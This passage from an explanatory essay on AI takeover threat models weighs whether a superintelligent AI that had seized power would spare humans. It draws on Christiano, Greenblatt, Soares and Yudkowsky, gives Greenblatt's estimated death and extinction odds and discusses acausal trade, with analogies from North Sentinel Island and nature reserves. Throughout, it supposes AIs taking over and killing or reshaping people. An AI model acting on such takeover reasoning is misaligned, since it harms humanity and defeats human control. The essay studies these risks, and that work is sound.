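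Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, it wouldn't need a large solar system to spare them. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 150,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

### What $100 a year could buy

Paul Christiano agrees that an AI would need some reason to spare people, but thinks almost any reason would be enough when sparing them takes so little. Replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Most societies would pay far more than that to preserve the environment, to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about, or even to treat fictional characters well.

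Suppose an AI would give up a share *s* of its resources to keep people alive, and that doing so takes a share *f*. It will spare them if

*s* > *f*

If *f* is a billionth, an AI willing to give up a millionth would give up a thousand times what sparing people requires. An AI willing to give up only a trillionth would let people die, unless *f* were at the bottom of Christiano's range.

Christiano acknowledges that a slight preference against people would be just as decisive. An AI that found people mildly unpleasant, or wanted the Earth in particular for some minor project, might kill everyone even though it gained almost no resources by doing so.

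Christiano expects AI systems to end up with many different desires, because training shapes their goals in a messy way. If an AI had 1,000 independent desires, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of including some concern for people, the chance that at least one did would be about 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the desires probably wouldn't be independent, since the same training process shapes them all and might leave concern for people out of every one.

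He has also argued that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures, even though humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. AI systems learn by imitating people, and companies train them to seem considerate, so he finds it odd to be confident that they will be a million times less kind than humans.

That is a reasonable argument against near-certainty, but it is weak evidence for any particular probability, because humans are the only example and an AI can learn to appear kind without being kind.

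### Greenblatt's estimates

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to quantify this, assuming that AIs had already taken over. They might then have a motive to keep people alive because they cared about them or because somebody else would reward the AIs for it.

He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In the long run, the AIs would lose well under a billionth of their resources. The loss is so small because an AI that spreads through space can keep gathering resources for billions of years, and a delay mainly means it reaches slightly fewer distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that the part of the universe we could ever affect shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so a month's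 delay would put about one part in 60 billion out of reach.

Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70 per cent. He also sees a 30 per cent chance that the AI would care enough to give up more than a thousandth of its resources, which would overcome most of the obstacles. This cuts the 20 per cent to about 15 and raises the result to 72 per cent. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which helps a little more. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

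Expansion is one of three ways he thinks people could die.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share die, including the cases of extinction |
| An AI that wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself, and holding on to power afterwards | 5% | 25% of people on average |

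The last row applies only if expansion doesn't cause extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, close to Greenblatt's total of about 25. Treating them as independent risks gives slightly under 23. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected death toll. On average, then, he expects a takeover to kill about half of all living people.

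His definitions affect these figures. He counts people as dead if an AI alters them so much, without their informed consent, that they become very different people. He doesn't count people as dead if they agree to have their brains scanned and run as software. Extinction means every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover.

All of these numbers are Greenblatt's guesses, and none comes from a measurement or a tested model. He says he ran out of time to discuss in detail why an AI might have a small motive to spare people, though the 85 per cent depends on it. A reader who accepted most of his reasoning put that figure at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If the reader is right and the rest of Greenblatt's calculation stays the same, the chance that expansion alone causes extinction rises from 15 per cent to well over half.

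Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover. He lowered this to about a third after more thought, and later to perhaps 20 per cent.

He doesn't think people should act very differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 per cent rather than 90 per cent. People would have lost control of their future either way.

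### How slight concern could fail

Greenblatt's 20 per cent covers several ways in which an AI could care a little about people and kill them anyway, including impatience. An AI that waits a month loses only one part in 60 billion of the value it could get if it values a galaxy equally whenever it gets it. If it values everything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait, it loses about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times as much. It would have to care about people much more to accept that loss.

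Impatience might also make a takeover less likely. Redwood Research points out that an impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover, especially one that takes years, and more reason to accept a deal that people offer now.

Competition could increase the loss from sparing people just as sharply. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that both double every year, and each can keep whatever it reaches first. If one stops growing for a month to protect people, it ends up with about 48.6 per cent of the total instead of 50. That is almost 3 per cent less than it would have had, whereas an AI with no competitor would lose next to nothing. If both industries doubled every week, the AI that stopped would end up with less than 5 per cent of the total.

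Both AIs could stop for the same month and keep their equal shares, but each would have to trust the other to stop. If only one of them cared about people, it would also have to persuade the other to wait or offer it something in return.

An AI might never get round to sparing people. People and organisations are bad at looking after very small priorities unrelated to their other work, because someone has to notice the problem, decide what to do and check that it happens. For example, most people would agree to spend a few pence a year to save an obscure species of snail, but have never done so. Greenblatt thinks an AI could neglect people in this way but probably wouldn't. An AI planning an entire planet's industry could presumably look after details better than a busy person can.

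Under some goals, every extra galaxy is equally valuable. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes pointed out that if sparing the Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion, that galaxy still contains about a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than one apple for every hundred peaches. An AI with a slight preference for saving the Earth could likewise choose the galaxy every time.

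The table below compares two AIs, again with invented numbers. One will give up as much as a millionth of its resources to save people. The other values people as much as 1,000 stars, however many resources it gains. Sparing people means giving up a billionth of the AI's resources.

| Stars the AI will control | Price of sparing people | AI that will give up a millionth | AI that values people at 1,000 stars |
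|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion (one galaxy) | 100 stars | Spares them | Spares them |
| 100 trillion | 100,000 stars | Spares them | Lets them die |
| 100 billion billion | 100 billion stars | Spares them | Lets them die |

The AI in the last column makes people less safe as it gets richer. It behaves like the agent that cares slightly about the human region in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem.

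Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means that an AI would give up a small share of its resources to spare people. If it would give up only a fixed number of stars, he would call that a slight preference, and he agrees that the size of the universe could outweigh it. He thinks slight caring is natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another commenter found it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share this human tendency to value additional resources less as the total grows.

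An AI with a satiable goal would avoid the problem. Once it had plenty of stars, one more galaxy would be worth so little to it that its concern for people could easily outweigh the gain, even if that concern was worth only 1,000 stars when stars were scarce. Greenblatt's 85 per cent therefore depends on whether an AI's desires are satiable, as well as on whether they include any concern for people.

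### Caring about something like people

Soares doubts that an AI would care about people even slightly. He argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that giving an AI slight care for people is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it good goals, if that care has to last as the AI becomes more capable and thinks over what it wants. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website for his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also calls even slight care unlikely.

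In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that a mind very different from ours probably wouldn't end up with anything we'd recognize as niceness. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and kindness merely tended to go along with that. Its form depended on many details of human minds and circumstances, and those details would differ for another kind of mind. Such a mind might treat people well while it was weak and then change once it had power, much as power corrupts people, but in a way nobody had known to guard against.

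Christiano takes the same details as evidence for his side. If ten separate features of human life each made people a little kinder, other minds would probably have some features with the same effect. The disagreement is hard to settle by argument, because nobody knows how many kinds of mind would develop kindness.

The more worrying doubt is that an AI that did care might not care about the people actually alive. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but such an AI might prefer to build an improved version of them. Greenblatt's more pessimistic reader pictured crude simulated people who praise the AI all day.

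Horses show how this can happen without cruelty. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Horses survived largely because people enjoyed having them, and their owners decided which breeds to keep and which animals could have foals.

An AI that only wanted humanity to continue could similarly keep a few thousand people alive while the other eight billion died. It might choose a forest band, which would need no power stations or imported food as long as its forest survived.

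Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes asking those being helped. He argued that if a weaker species told people their help was as bad as murder, most people would stop and try something else. Soares said the exchange had raised his estimate of the chance that an AI would keep people alive and distort them instead of killing them, plausibly to at least one in a thousand. He was unsure what estimate he would settle on.

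A commenter on his post suggested that an AI might spare people without feeling affection for them. If it had learned from human culture, it might respect the boundaries of any creature it found already living somewhere. It wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid encroaching on those who existed, in remote places as well as in cities.

### Payment from strangers

Even an AI with no concern for people might spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. If it later met aliens who cared about humans, it could benefit from having kept some alive, or at least from having recorded their brains. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes another possible arrangement, in which a distant civilisation that had built its own AI safely runs many simulated worlds where an AI takes over, and rewards the AIs that let people live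 freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people in case it was. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance of winning a thousandth of a universe, it would be willing to give up as much as a billionth of a universe for that chance, which is about the most Greenblatt thinks it would lose by sparing people. Bargains like this, between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other, are called acausal trade. Greenblatt has said that perhaps 60 per cent of his expectation that an AI would have a small motive to spare people comes from trade of some kind, and 40 per cent from AIs caring for their own reasons. But the distant parties might have better uses for their resources, or might be satisfied with stored brain records, and the AI might not accept the reasoning. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell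 people's recorded brains to aliens, but he points out that most people would regard what happened to them before the sale as death.

### North Sentinel Island

Some people already live beside neighbours who could easily overpower them but don't. A hunter-gatherer people live on North Sentinel Island, which covers about 60 km² in the Bay of Bengal, and attack nearly everyone who lands. Most estimates of their population lie between 50 and 200. India claims the island and has a navy and an air force, but it forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles (about 9 km).

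The island makes up roughly one part in 55,000 of India's land. That share is about 18,000 times the billionth that Greenblatt thinks an AI would need to give up. India's real sacrifice is smaller than the island's share of the land, because a forested island ringed by reefs would earn much less than average Indian land. India also pays for patrols, but the coast guard would have to watch those waters anyway.

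Disease is the main official reason for the ban. In 1880, the British officer Maurice Portman took an elderly couple and four children from the island to Port Blair, where they quickly fell ill. The couple died, and he sent the children home with presents. Introduced diseases also killed most of the other peoples of the Andaman Islands, so Indian officials know what contact could do. Even so, Indian expeditions kept bringing coconuts and other gifts from 1967 until the 1990s. The government then gave up trying to make friends, so the restraint that now protects the islanders is about thirty years old.

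India has left the islanders alone even after they killed outsiders. In 2006 they killed two Indian fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and drove off a helicopter that came for the bodies. In 2018 they killed John Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. India arrested people who had helped him, but sent no expedition to punish the islanders and left his body where it was.

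Keeping individuals out has been harder. Fishermen poach in the surrounding waters, and in March 2025 another American landed on the beach, left a can of cola and a coconut, and filmed his visit before the police arrested him. He could easily have brought a disease. Officials can also overlook a small priority. A few months before Chau's death, the government dropped a permit requirement for foreigners on 29 islands, including North Sentinel, to encourage tourism. The older ban on approaching North Sentinel still applied.

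India has been less careful with Great Nicobar, an island it has a use for. The island lies near one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and the Shompen, a few hundred people who mostly avoid outsiders, live in its forests. In 2022 the government gave environmental approval for a port, an airport, a power station and a town there, at a planned cost of about $9 billion. Officials say the project won't displace the Shompen. Critics fear the new arrivals will bring diseases and destroy the forest the Shompen depend on.

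The contrast partly supports Christiano's argument. India protects isolated people when it gives up little by doing so, but less reliably when it would have to give up more. For an AI with enough resources, even leaving Great Nicobar alone would be a small sacrifice.

But anthropologists, courts, journalists and foreign campaigners all put pressure on India's government, and officials who broke the rules could lose their jobs, so India's restraint doesn't depend on a single ruler's slight preference. After a takeover, nobody except perhaps other AIs would be left to put such pressure on an AI.

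### Nature reserves

Nature reserves are evidence of what people will pay to protect creatures that can't reciprocate. About 17 per cent of the world's land is in some kind of protected area. In 2020, Waldron and colleagues estimated that the world spent about $24 billion a year on such areas, which is 240 million times Christiano's $100 and roughly 0.03 per cent of the world's income. If AIs gave up even a thousandth of that percentage of their resources for people, it would be about 300 times the billionth that sparing people might require.

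Some of this generosity is self-interested, since reserves also attract tourists and protect water supplies. People have also often protected land that nobody much wanted. Joppa and Pfaff (2009) found that protected areas tend to be higher, steeper and further from roads and cities than other land in the same country. Many of them would have kept much of their forest without protection, for the same reason that kings stayed out of the hills. It is therefore hard to tell how much of that 17 per cent was spared out of concern and how much because it was hard to reach.

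Legal protection often fails when people find a use for the land. Jones and colleagues (2018) found that about a third of protected land was under intense human pressure, such as farming, roads or towns. Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019) counted more than 3,700 cases since 1892 of governments weakening, shrinking or abolishing protected areas. Most of those changes were linked to mining, logging, dams and other large-scale uses of the land.

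Governments have also removed people to protect nature reserves. In 1959, the British colonial authorities moved the Maasai out of the Serengeti, where they had grazed cattle for generations, to keep the plains for wild animals. The authorities cared enough about the place to give up grazing land for it. An AI with a slight fondness for life on Earth might similarly protect a remote forest and decide that the forest would do better without the families who hunt in it.
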